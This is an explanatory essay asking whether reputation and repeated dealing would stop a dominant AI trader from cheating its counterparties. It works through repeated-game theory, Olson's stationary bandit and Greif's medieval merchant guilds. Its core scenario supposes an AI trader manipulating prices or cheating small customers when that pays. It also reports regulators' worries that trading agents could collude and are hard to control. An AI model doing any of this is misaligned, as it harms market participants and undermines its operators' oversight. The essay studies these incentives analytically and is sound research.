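# Whether reputation and repeated dealings restrain a dominant AI trader

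## How future dealings can discipline a trader

Economists cite reputation and repeated dealing as two of the main reasons traders keep their word when nobody forces them to. A merchant who delivers bad cloth profits once but can lose the buyer's later orders. The merchant therefore has a selfish reason to deliver good cloth if the buyer would notice bad cloth, could buy elsewhere, and would otherwise place later orders worth more to the merchant than the gain from cheating.

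Those conditions seem less likely to hold when one side is very large. An AI system might be a party to 40% of all trades in a market, with ten thousand small counterparties (the traders on the other side of its trades). No single counterparty would matter much to its profit, and its own orders would move the price, which makes it a dominant trader. If it found a way to cheat, perhaps by pushing the price up just before customers have to buy, would the prospect of dealing with them again next week still deter it?

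One view is that the prospect of future dealings does restrain a dominant AI trader, because no one else has as much future business in that market to lose. Another is that the trader is too large for its customers to punish, since losing any one of them does it little harm and ten thousand customers can hardly act together. A third is that law and market rules restrain the trader, and concern for future business adds little.

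### The repeated game

Game theorists call a single round of dealing the stage game. The trader chooses whether to deal honestly or cheat, and the counterparty chooses whether to trade at all. If they meet only once and cheating pays more, the trader cheats. A counterparty who foresees this stays away, so both miss a trade that would have benefited them. In a repeated game, they play the stage game many times and can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. The simplest such response is a trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until the other cheats and then stops cooperating.

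Whether the threat works depends on how much the trader cares about later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. A payoff of 100 next period is worth 100 × δ now. If the trader discounts only because money earns interest at a rate r per period, δ = 1/(1 + r), so an interest rate of 5% gives a δ of about 0.952. The chance that the relationship ends anyway lowers δ further. A one-in-ten chance each period that the market closes or the operator switches the program off multiplies δ by 0.9.

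The folk theorem, which circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, describes how much good behaviour threats of this kind can support. It relies on the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as it can. If every counterparty refused to deal and the trader had no other market, its minmax payoff would be zero. If it could earn 4 per period elsewhere, no boycott could push it below 4. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the classical result that, if players are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each of them more than the minmax payoff can arise in equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its strategy alone. In the proof, everyone follows an agreed pattern of play, and if one player departs from it, the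 others hold that player to the minmax payoff from then on. For a patient player, this loss exceeds whatever the departure earned.

The folk theorem does not require the agreed pattern to be fair. Suppose an honest trade is worth 3 to a counterparty each period and staying out is worth nothing. An arrangement in which the trader skims off 2 of the 3 each period also meets the theorem's condition, because the counterparty still gets 1. So does one in which the trader cheats every tenth round and everyone tolerates it, as long as the other nine rounds make up for the loss. The theorem shows which outcomes patient players could sustain, but it gives no reason to expect honest dealing over skimming, so it is a mistake to cite it as evidence that large traders will behave well.

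Punishing a trader can also hurt the punisher. A pension fund that boycotts the dominant trader may give up the best price in the market. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that for a threat to be credible, "it must also be in the interest of the punishers to punish". Their two-player proof meets this condition by having both players respond to any departure from the expected play with the harshest play for a fixed number of periods. With more than two players, they add rewards for those who carried out the punishment, and they need a further condition on the payoffs, roughly that the group can reward one member without rewarding all. They also assume that players can observe one another's past actions, which is far from true of ten thousand strangers who each see little beyond their own trades.

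A known last round creates another problem, because the trader then has no future dealings to protect and so cheats. Everyone foresees this, so the trader has nothing to protect in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin give the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats. When the game has a fixed end date, the only equilibrium is to cheat in every round. Cooperation can survive if players are unsure what sort of player they face, and models of reputation build on this uncertainty.

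### When cheating pays

Much of the dispute comes down to one comparison. Let the trader earn a profit P in every period of honest dealing. If it cheats, it gains an extra G once, and then loses L in each later period because some business has gone. Honesty is worth P now and P in every later period. Cheating is worth P + G now and P − L in every later period. P cancels out, which leaves G on one side and a stream of losses on the other. The present value of that stream is

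δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = L × δ/(1 − δ).

So cheating does not pay if

G ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ), or, rearranged, δ ≥ G/(G + L).

Suppose G = 60 and the trader's whole profit per period from this market is 10. If every counterparty leaves, L = 10 and δ must be at least 60/70, or about 0.857. If only 5% of the business leaves, L falls to 0.5 and δ must be at least 60/60.5, or about 0.992. Equivalently, the interest rate r must be no higher than L/G.

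| Share of business lost | L | Lowest δ at which cheating does not pay | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.857 | 16.7% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.923 | 8.3% |
| 20% | 2 | 0.968 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.8% |

The length of a period determines how demanding these numbers are. If it is a year, a gain of 60 equals six years of profit, which is a very large gain from cheating. A trader that discounts at 8% a year would then hold back if half its business were at stake, but not if a fifth were. If the period is a trading day, the same 60 is only six days' profit, and the discount rate of 8% a year is about 0.03% a day. Even a 5% loss of business would then deter the trader, because the lost profit would cancel the gain in 120 days and continue to grow. A modest loss of business is therefore a stronger deterrent to a fast trader that earns a little on each of very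 many trades than to one that relies on a few large deals.

The formula also assumes that customers who leave never return. If all of them leave but return after five periods, the trader loses at most 50 and gains 60, so cheating is profitable however patient the trader is. With δ at 0.95, customers must stay away for at least eight periods to make cheating unprofitable.

The dominant trader's size does not by itself change the threshold. Suppose it cheats only the counterparties who bring in 5% of its profit, takes 3 from them instead of the 60 it could take from everyone, and loses them all. The threshold is 3/3.5, or 6/7, the same as if it had cheated and lost everyone. The threat of losing future business weakens when the trader can take from the whole market at once but only a few of those it harmed leave. Moving a price has this effect, so manipulation matters more here than the merchant's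 bad cloth.

### Where the losses come from

L combines different kinds of losses. Counterparties who were cheated may retaliate by refusing to deal, sending smaller orders or insisting on better terms. People the trader never cheated may also refuse to deal, joining the victims in a collective boycott. All of these responses require customers to know who did the cheating.

A trader's market stake is the future profit it expects from a market that keeps working well. Cheating can damage that stake even if nobody knows who cheated or intends to punish the trader. If investors come to believe that somebody is rigging prices, they trade less with everyone, and a firm with 40% of the volume bears about 40% of the lost profit. A small trader that cheats can mostly ignore the harm, since nearly all of it falls on others.

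Authorities can also impose sanctions: fines, orders to repay, bans from trading. These do not depend on whether customers can organise or even whether they noticed, though they do depend on evidence that satisfies a regulator or a court. With R for the loss per period from retaliation, M for the loss per period from market damage, and S for the expected sanction (its size times the chance of receiving it, falling due next period), the condition becomes

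G ≤ (R + M) × δ/(1 − δ) + δS.

A trader with δ = 0.95 that stands to lose only 5% of its business gives up 9.5 in present value by cheating, against a gain of 60. For the law to make cheating unprofitable, the expected sanction S has to be at least about 53. If the authorities catch one such act in four, the sanction itself must be at least about 213, or three and a half times the trader's gain.

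These restraints are hard to tell apart in practice. A firm may behave well because it fears losing customers, being punished by its regulator or being left with a market where no one trades. Two restraints can also act at once, as when a firm is fined and then loses clients because of it.

### Moving the price

A trader's price impact is the change in price that its own orders cause. Part of it may be temporary, fading once the orders stop, and part may be permanent, because other traders conclude that the orders reflected real information. Price impact is not an offence in itself, since every large order has some. An honest firm treats it as a cost to keep down, while manipulators use it deliberately.

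Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false picture of supply or demand. Other traders react, the price shifts, and the spoofer trades at the better price. In a corner, a trader gains control of enough of an asset to dictate the price to those who must buy it, such as people who earlier promised to deliver it. Predatory trading exploits or causes another trader's need to buy or sell in a hurry. A predator might sell alongside a fund that is being forced out of its positions, drive the price down further, and buy back at the lower price once the fund has finished.

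These practices differ in how much their victims can see. The victim of a corner usually finds out who has the goods. Someone who bought at a price a spoofer had pushed up may never learn of the manipulation, in which case R in the formula is close to zero, no matter how angry that person would have been if they had known.

### AI traders in late 2026

An AI trader can be a reinforcement-learning program, which tries actions and comes to favour those that earned the most reward; a language-model agent, which uses the kind of system behind chatbots to look up data and place orders; or a firm run largely by such systems. Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had the learning program in mind in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech on whether AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Regulation Tomorrow's (2024) summary of the speech, a deep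 trading algorithm passes market data through layers of weighted connections tuned by training, and its output can be an electronic order ready to trade.

Bracket22 is a small example of a firm run by AI. A profile on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, describes how Brian Kelly works there with four AI agents. One tests strategies, one reads technical signals, one argues against the investment case and one coordinates the rest. Kelly puts the yearly cost at $30,000 to $40,000, compared with about $5 million for his previous fund. He trades only his own money, makes the final decisions himself and has published no returns.

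Large institutions had moved more cautiously. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that trading firms used the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, and not for fully autonomous trading. Firms struggled to predict what the systems would do and to keep them within bounds when market conditions changed. The Bank added that firms might rely on AI more directly in trading decisions if it began to beat traditional models in testing. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described the same pattern and said it "could change quickly".

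As of November, the Financial Policy Committee considered the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The same article reports an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. About 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The respondents were financial firms of all kinds, so the share of trading desks that let an agent trade freely could be higher or lower. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that agents had become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents had illustrated how hard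 they are to control.

*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders did not expect AI agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The traders have an interest in saying so, but the relationships they value are a form of repeated dealing.

Autonomous trading had spread faster among small investors. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the American broker Public began rolling out agents on March 31, Robinhood opened share trading to customers' AI agents on May 27, Coinbase did the same for cryptocurrency on June 11, and SoFi launched its own product later that month. By September, Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) had described Americans who handed their stock portfolios to agents. Robinhood classes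 its customers' agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit. On June 23, seven members of Congress wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to ask how it would police such trading. One of their concerns was whether anyone could hold the AI's developers accountable.

The AI agents that trade with considerable freedom are mostly small counterparties. Jakubowski (2026) reported in November, in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, that officials worry about what many agents might do together, including collusion. But nobody has publicly identified an AI trader that dominates a major market. Evidence on how one would behave has to come from theory, simulated markets, and large firms that trade through people and conventional algorithms and have already faced the temptation to exploit their market power.

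## The case that future dealings restrain a dominant trader

Game theorists' work on reputation provides much of the support for the view that future dealings restrain a dominant trader. They have studied the value of a good reputation in a setting much like this one, where one patient player deals with a long series of short-run players who each care only about the present round.

### The product-choice game

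The standard example is the product-choice game. A firm chooses high or low quality. A customer, who cannot see the quality before paying, buys the firm's expensive product if they trust the firm and its cheap one if they don't. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) uses the payoffs below, where the first number in each pair is the firm's.

| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
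|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For a dominant trader, high quality would mean filling orders at fair prices, and a counterparty who trusted it would send a large order instead of a small one. Whatever the customer does, the firm gets 1 more from supplying low quality than from supplying high quality. Customers who expect low quality do better not to trust, so in a single round the firm and the customer get 1 each. With high quality and trust, the firm would have got 2 and the customer 3. Customers are willing to trust if they think the chance of high quality is at least one half, the point at which both choices are worth 1.5 to them.

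Even if the game repeats, the firm cannot win customers over with promises about later rounds, because each customer buys once and picks whatever is best in that round. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) shows which average payoffs a patient long-run player can receive in equilibrium against such opponents. In the product-choice game, the firm can average anything from 1 to 2. It gets 1 if it always supplies low quality and nobody trusts it, and 2 if it always supplies high quality and customers trust it as long as it has never supplied low quality.

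Customers sacrifice nothing by punishing in this way, unlike in a boycott on principle. A customer who has just seen low quality expects more of it and stops trusting out of self-interest. Ten thousand counterparties could therefore punish a dominant trader without organising, as long as they could all see its record. But they will not punish it in ways that hurt themselves. In one example from Fudenberg and colleagues, an opponent who thought ahead could hold the long-run player to a payoff of −2, while short-run opponents can hold it only to 0, because the harsher action would hurt them in the round they took it.

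The upper limit of 2 is less obvious, because the firm could earn more if customers could watch how it made its choices. Suppose it tossed a coin every round and supplied high quality on heads and low quality on tails. Customers would be just willing to trust it, and it would average 2.5. A patient firm could keep this up if customers could inspect the coin after each round, but not if they see only the quality. Low quality would earn the firm 1 more in any round, so it will supply high quality on heads only if low quality brings enough distrust in later rounds to cancel that gain. But the coin comes up tails half the time, so the firm repeatedly faces that distrust even when it keeps to its plan, and its average falls to 2. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, the best payoff drops from 3 to 2 for the same reason, however patient the player is, as long as it discounts the future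 at all.

If counterparties can see afterwards how each order went, a trader that skims a random half of its orders earns no more in the long run than one that treats every order fairly.

### How a small chance of honesty helps

A range from 1 to 2 still includes outcomes in which nobody trusts the firm. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that a patient firm can avoid these outcomes if customers are slightly unsure what kind of firm it is.

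Suppose customers initially think there is a 1% chance that the firm is a commitment type, which always supplies high quality. An AI trader of this type could be a program with a fixed rule against cheating. The firm is actually an ordinary profit-seeking one, but customers cannot tell. Its reputation is the probability they assign to its being the commitment type.

Suppose the ordinary firm copies the commitment type and supplies high quality in every round. Customers refuse to trust it only in rounds when they put the chance of high quality at one half or less. When they then receive high quality, they update the firm's reputation by Bayes' rule, dividing it by the chance they had given to high quality. Since that chance was at most one half, the reputation at least doubles. Six doublings take it from 1% to 64%, but a seventh would take it to 128%, which is impossible for a probability.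 The firm therefore faces at most six rounds of distrust in any equilibrium. In every other round customers trust it and it earns 2.

The firm may do something else in equilibrium, but it could always have copied the commitment type, so its equilibrium payoff cannot be lower than copying would earn. Rounds of distrust cost the most if they come first, and the firm earns 0 in each. Its average payoff is then 2 × δ⁶. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a general form of this bound. Applied to the product-choice game, it produces these guaranteed payoffs:

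| δ | Starting reputation of 1% (at most 6 rounds of distrust) | Starting reputation of one in a million (at most 19) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.96 |

The guarantee of 0.75 is useless because the firm can get 1 without any reputation. But if a trader plays one round a day and discounts the future at 8% a year, its discount factor δ is about 0.9997, and it is guaranteed about 1.99 even when its starting reputation is one in a million.

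Customers only have to come to expect high quality in the next round, as Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. They never have to conclude that the firm is the honest type. The theorem also holds if they think the firm might be one of various other types, as long as they give the honest type some chance.

A large trader can get through the rounds of distrust quickly. If everyone sees how each trade turns out, a trader that deals every second could win trust within minutes, while a firm that makes one deal a month might need half a year.

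The trader also benefits from having small counterparties that think only of today's trade. Wolitzky explains why the theorem can fail against an opponent who plans ahead. Such an opponent might suspect that the trader will treat them fairly only until they commit serious business to it. Fair treatment of small orders can't disprove this, however long it lasts. A counterparty with one order to place today has no reason to worry about this. A dominant trader may therefore find it easier to earn the trust of ten thousand small customers than of one large pension fund.

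### What counterparties have to see

In the product-choice game, even a distrustful customer buys something and finds out how good it is. But someone who stays out of a market learns nothing about how the trader would have treated their order. Levine and Fudenberg therefore weaken their result for games in which the players do not move at the same time, because an observer may then be unable to tell two different strategies apart. A trader can still build a reputation if wary counterparties send it small orders, but not if they send none. Dominance probably helps, because a trader on one side of 40% of all trades is hard to avoid completely.

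Distrust may also end dealings before the trader has won anyone over. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that a long enough run of low quality can force a firm out of business, and that trading may stop well before customers have made as many mistakes as the theorem allows. This is a greater danger for a new trader with little money than for one that already dominates its market.

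Noise in the record has a slower effect. If a bad price could reflect either bad luck or unfair treatment, customers who have seen years of fair dealing will blame luck, so the trader can cheat occasionally with little harm to its reputation each time. Wolitzky describes a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that under such conditions these lapses eventually use up the reputation. The trader still gets a good average payoff, because a discounted average depends mostly on the early rounds, but customers who arrive late may meet a trader with no reputation left to protect. Reputations last longer if customers think the trader's underlying type might change at any time. A firm that periodically replaced its trading model would give them a reason to think so, and would have to keep proving that it deals fairly.

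The guarantee can hold even if each customer sees only the firm's most recent action. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, shows this for versions of the product-choice game in which the firm saves less by cutting quality when customers trust it than when they do not. The guarantee would not help if the trader could erase that record or trade under a new name.

### A large share of the damage

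A large trader also has a stake in the market to protect, even if nobody finds out who cheated. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained a similar incentive with two kinds of bandit. Roving bandits take everything they find, since they will not be back. A stationary bandit holds a territory and taxes the same people every year, so he gains by leaving them enough to keep producing and by keeping other bandits out. Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, who taxed heavily but also used his army against bandits. Most people in his domain apparently preferred him to roving bandits.

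McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call such a ruler's stake in his territory "encompassing" and argue that it limits how much he takes and leads him to pay for public goods. The same reasoning applies to a market. A market's future surplus is the present value of what all participants together expect to gain from trading there. A trader that expects a share *s* of that surplus bears *s* times any damage to it.

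Suppose a manipulation would earn the trader $10 million and frighten away enough business to cost the market $100 million in future surplus.

| Trader's share of future surplus | Its part of the damage | Net result of manipulating | Damage per $1 gained at which it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 million | gains $8 million | $50 |
| 60% | $60 million | loses $50 million | $1.67 |

The dividing line is a share of 10%. The last column follows Olson's reciprocal rule, under which a self-interested group stops taking more when each further dollar it takes costs society 1/*s* dollars. He used the rule to explain why narrow lobbies do so much harm. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop until the damage is at least a hundred times what it gains.

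By this argument, a trader is a concern when it is large enough to move prices but would receive only a small share of the future surplus. Trading volume is a poor guide to that share. A trader might take one side of 40% of all trades but earn a thin margin on each, while investors and the companies that raise money in the market receive nearly all the surplus.

A ruler with an encompassing interest still takes as much as he can. Olson says that he raises taxes until any further rise would shrink the economy enough to lower his own receipts, and that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain did this. Suppose a dominant trader can add a few cents to the price of every share it sells, and each added cent drives away 10% of the original volume. At 5 cents it keeps half the volume and collects 250 cents for every 100 shares it used to sell. At 6 cents it would collect only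 240, so it stops at 5. Its stake in the market keeps it from ruining the market, but not from charging customers close to the most they can bear.

A dominant trader would take less if it also earned money in the market in some other way. Olson compares a ruler who collects a third of national income in taxes with a majority that taxes at the same rate and earns another third at work. When one more dollar of tax shrinks the economy by three dollars, the ruler breaks even, but the majority also loses a dollar of earnings and so prefers a lower tax. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority with a large enough share of market earnings redistributes nothing to itself. The nearest equivalent in a market would be a trading firm owned by its customers, since its owners would bear most of any overcharge.

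The argument also depends on the ruler's time horizon. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than that year's tax on it, and one with no interest in the future behaves like a roving bandit. Olson calls cases of monarchs confiscating property, repudiating loans and debasing the coinage "almost beyond counting". A firm that tunes its trading program to maximise each day's profit may give the program a one-day horizon, even if the firm expects to be in business for decades.

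Olson chose these cases to illustrate his theory, and they concern rulers, so they only loosely support a claim about traders. He also thought that self-interest was not enough. No court can hold an autocrat to his promise to respect his subjects' property, so they can never fully believe it, and they invest less than they would under a government bound by law.

### When toughness pays better than fairness

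The main objection to the reputation argument is that Levine and Fudenberg's theorem guarantees the large player a good payoff but does not directly restrict how that player treats others. The guaranteed payoff is the one from the player's best available commitment, which need not involve treating others well.

In the chain-store game, a chain faces a series of possible competitors, one in each town. If a competitor enters, the chain can fight a price war, in which they each lose 1, or accommodate the competitor and get 0. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns more than 1. In Wolitzky's account, when everyone knows that the chain is an ordinary profit-seeker and the number of towns is fixed, every competitor enters and the chain never fights. But if there is a small chance that the chain is a tough type that always fights, competitors stay out until the last few towns, and the number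 of those last towns does not grow with the length of the series. They stay out because even an ordinary chain would fight early entrants to be taken for the tough type. A dominant trader could deter rival dealers in the same way, by selling at a loss against any newcomer that offered customers better prices. Patience and size help a trader build a reputation for toughness just as they help it build one for fairness.

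Even where fairness is the best commitment, the trader may not practise it consistently. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2021) asked how often a patient player must take its best commitment action if it can build a reputation. In some equilibria of the product-choice game, the firm supplies high quality in nearly every round. With the payoffs above, their formula also allows equilibria in which it does so in only about a third of rounds. On average, in every three rounds of such an equilibrium, customers trust the firm twice, and it supplies high quality once and low quality once. In the remaining round, they do not trust it and it supplies low quality. The firm earns 2 + 3 + 1, an average of 2 per round, the same as it would earn from constant high quality. Customers average about 1.33 per round, compared with 3 under constant high quality.

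Supporters of the first view can reply that the theorem at least rules out constant cheating in such a game, and that the minimum rises as customers become harder to please. Li and Pei show that the minimum depends on how sure customers must be of high quality before they trust the firm, and so on how good their alternative is. The figures below apply their formula to the same game, changing only what customers get when they do not trust the firm.

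| Customers' payoff from not trusting | Chance of high quality they require | Lowest share of rounds with high quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 lower | 25% | 14% |
| As in the game | 50% | 33% |
| 0.8 higher | 90% | 82% |

A rival dealer with decent prices improves what customers can get by leaving the dominant trader. The dominant trader then has to deal fairly most of the time to keep their trust. If it uses a reputation for toughness to drive the rival away, customers will put up with worse treatment, so its reputations for toughness and for fair dealing can work against each other.

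Researchers have had trouble testing such predictions. As of 2021, Li and Pei knew of no laboratory experiment in which one patient player of uncertain type faced a series of short-run players. Outside the laboratory, economists can observe what a firm did, but usually not its payoffs or the probability with which it chose each action. Li and Pei suggest studying a chain that operates in many separate places, where customers know only their local branch, because how often each action appears across branches would reveal those probabilities.

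The case for restraint is strongest where counterparties can see how the trader has treated others, can send their orders elsewhere, and would send it much more business if they trusted it. It is weakest where they have to trade with it regardless, as when a buyer must deliver shares by Friday and can get them from only one seller. The equivalent in the product-choice game is a customer who has to buy the expensive product. The firm then earns 3 in every round by providing low quality and only 2 by keeping a promise of high quality, so a reputation for fairness would cost it money however patient it was.

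## The case that size defeats punishment

Counterparties who are free to leave may still be unable to punish a very large trader, because it loses little when any one of them leaves. Economists have analyzed this problem in detail for the ruler of a medieval trading city. Such a ruler wanted foreign merchants for the taxes they paid, but once they arrived he could seize their goods or let his subjects do so. In Boston, England, around 1241, a quarrel over an unpaid loan ended with English merchants beating the Flemish merchants in the town and taking the silver cups off their table. King Edward I acknowledged in 1283 that many merchants stayed away from England because their property was not safe there.

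In the product-choice game, a customer who sees low quality has reason to expect more of it. But a ruler who dealt with many merchants at once could choose which of them to rob, so the ones he spared had less reason to leave. Around 1050, for example, the ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders a 10% tariff instead of the lawful 5%, and charged nobody else extra.

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast published a model of the ruler's temptation in 1994. Greif restated the model in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (2006), which explains merchant guilds as a response to that temptation.

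### A city and its merchants

In the model, x merchants visit a city each period, and the value of their trade is f(x). The city taxes this value at a rate τ and spends c per unit of value on protecting the merchants, so it earns (τ − c)f(x) if it is honest. It can also cheat a fraction ε of the merchants by taxing them without protecting them, which saves it εcf(x). The cheated merchants get nothing for their goods.

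More merchants bring more trade up to x\*, where f(x) is highest. Greif calls x\* the efficient volume. The curve is flat there (f′(x\*) = 0), so adding or removing one merchant barely changes the total.

Suppose each merchant knows only how the city has treated him, and anyone it cheats never comes back. If the city cheats a fraction ε once and is honest from then on, its payoff is

f(x\*)(τ − c(1 − ε)) + γ(τ − c)f((1 − ε)x\*),

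where γ = δ/(1 − δ) is the present value of receiving 1 in every later period. As ε rises from zero, this payoff changes at the rate

cf(x\*) − γ(τ − c)x\*f′(x\*) = cf(x\*) > 0.

The first term is the money the city saves now, and the second is the future profit it loses. Since f′(x\*) is zero, the second term disappears however large γ is. The city can therefore always gain by cheating a few merchants. So if only the victims stay away, no equilibrium has honest dealing at the efficient volume, however patient the city is (Greif's Proposition 4.1).

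Let f(x) = x(2 − x), which peaks at 1 when x = 1. With τ = 0.2 and c = 0.1, an honest city earns 0.1 per period. With δ = 0.95, γ is 19. If the city cheats 1% of the merchants, it saves 0.001. The remaining 99% bring trade worth 0.9999, so its profit falls by only 0.00001 per period.

| What happens | City's gain now | Future profit lost (present value) |
|---|---|---|
| City cheats 1%, and they leave | 0.001 | 0.00019 |
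| City cheats everyone, and they all leave | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| City cheats 1%, and everyone leaves | 0.001 | 1.9 |

Robbing every merchant would cost the city far more than it earned, but robbing 1% of them earns five times what it costs. Cheating is profitable as long as the victims are fewer than 1/19 of the merchants, or about 5.3%. If the city is more patient, with δ at 0.999, the limit falls to 0.1% but not to zero.

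The theorem matters less than it may seem to. Once some merchants have left, each remaining merchant is worth more to the city. In the example, the city has no reason to cheat anyone when 97.3% or fewer of the original number are trading, and at 97.3% their trade is still worth 99.9% of the maximum. The model therefore predicts that a patient city will cheat a small minority and deal honestly with everyone else.

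Greif also considers the case where, for each victim, up to K merchants hear of the abuse and stay away. The theorem still holds for every K, but only because it treats each merchant as infinitely small, so the loss of K merchants is still zero. In practice, word of mouth can matter a great deal. Suppose the example has 10,000 merchants. If only the victims leave, the city can profitably cheat up to 526 of them. If ten merchants leave for each victim, it can profitably cheat only 5. If 23 leave for each victim, cheating even one is unprofitable.

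### When a counterparty is worth little

These results depend on what the city saves by cheating, as well as on its size. In Greif's model, the city saves the average cost of protection on each merchant it cheats. Harbord and von der Fehr (2012), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, instead assume that it saves only the marginal cost, meaning the amount by which its total bill would fall if those merchants were absent. In the example, cheating 1% of merchants then gains the city 0.00001 and costs it 0.00019, while cheating everyone gains 0.1 and costs 1.9. The loss is 19 times the gain in both cases, so cheating a few is no more tempting than cheating all, and the merchants need no guild.

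A city is tempted to cheat a few merchants when it can take more from each one than it loses when he leaves. Harbord and von der Fehr accept that this is true when a ruler confiscates goods, since a merchant's cargo is worth just as much to the ruler when the port is crowded.

The same gap can arise in a financial market. Suppose a dealer can take $1,000 from a client by filling an order at a bad price, and the client's future orders are worth $5,000 to the dealer. Cheating would normally cost the dealer more than it gained, because the client would leave. But if the dealer has only enough capital to serve some of the clients who want its services, another client replaces the one who leaves, and the dealer keeps the $1,000 at no cost. A dominant trader is more likely than a small one to have clients waiting, because they have nowhere better to go. A large trader that earns a steady margin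 on every order and could always handle more would still lose the margin on the departing client's future orders.

The city also has to be able to tell merchants apart. A dealer that quotes each client a separate price can easily tell its clients apart. Singling out the clients who matter least is much harder on an exchange where traders do not know who they are trading with.

### Why boycotts unravel

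A collective boycott would remove the temptation to cheat. In Greif's next version of the model, a guild announces an embargo if it discovers that the city has cheated, and every merchant then stays away. The guild need not detect cheating reliably. Even if cheating 1% of merchants carries only a 1% chance of an embargo, the expected loss in the example is 0.019, which is 19 times the gain. Honest dealing at the efficient volume is then an equilibrium if c ≤ γ(τ − c). This condition depends on the average value of merchants to the city, so it no longer matters that the last merchant is worth nothing to it.

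It is hard to explain why merchants whom the city did not cheat would obey an embargo. In this equilibrium, they stay away because they expect the city to rob anyone who comes during the embargo. The city would rob them because it expects no future trade whatever it does. Greif finds this implausible, since a city desperate for trade would surely welcome the first merchants to come back.

The city would also have good reason to treat returning merchants well. In the example, each merchant brings almost twice as much trade when the market is nearly empty as when it is full. The city would lose a lot by cheating one, and the merchants know this, so they can safely return without a guild's protection until trade has grown enough that the city would again gain by cheating. An embargo that nobody enforces therefore cannot cut the city's income below what it earns at that volume of trade.

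The table applies Greif's formula for this volume to the example with different discount factors.

| δ | Share of merchants who can safely trade during the embargo | Cost to the city of an unenforced embargo | Cost of a complete embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.0375 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 85.7% | 0.0082 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 97.3% | 0.0014 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 0.0003 | 9.9 |

With δ at 0.95, the unenforced embargo would deter the city from cheating 1% of merchants for a gain of 0.001, but not from cheating 2%. Patience strengthens the case for restraint in most reputation models, but here it makes an unenforced embargo a weaker punishment, because more merchants can trust a more patient city to treat them honestly.

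Guilds tried to stop merchants from breaking embargoes. Many guilds held exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and Greif argues that the profits from these rights kept members in line, because a member who broke an embargo would lose them. Flemish regulations of 1240 barred any merchant who defied the guild's decisions from selling, lodging or eating with the others, and fined anyone who ignored the ban. When a Genoese merchant fell ill in Central Asia in 1343 and hurried home through Tabriz, a Persian city under a Genoese embargo, his father had to justify the journey to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted the son because he had carried no merchandise. During an embargo of Norway in 1284, German towns posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Norway depended on imported grain, and famine forced it to give in.

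### Three embargoes of Bruges

German merchants got trading privileges in Bruges, the great market of Flanders, in 1252. They ran an office there called the Kontor, which any German merchant in the city could join. The city repeatedly broke the privileges, and in 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. Two years of negotiation produced a new agreement, and they returned.

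Bruges then kept its promises to the other foreign merchants but not to the Germans. Greif argues that this was because the Italian and Spanish merchants were well organised, while the Kontor had authority only over Germans who were in Bruges. It could not stop other Germans from coming to trade there during an embargo, so Bruges did not take its threats seriously.

By 1307 this had changed, which Greif attributes to events during the Norwegian embargo. Bremen had refused to take part, and the other German towns had shut its merchants out of every Kontor. In 1307 the Germans left Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners. They returned in 1309 after the city accepted their terms, which it kept for decades.

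Relations broke down again around 1350, mainly because Bruges would not compensate the Germans for their losses in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1356 the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, held its first general assembly and took control of the Kontor. It declared an embargo in 1358 and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to split the towns by offering privileges to Cologne, a member, and to outsiders such as Kampen. Kampen accepted, but Cologne refused. As Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders* recounts, grain grew scarce in Bruges, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemish had accepted almost all of the Hansa's demands.

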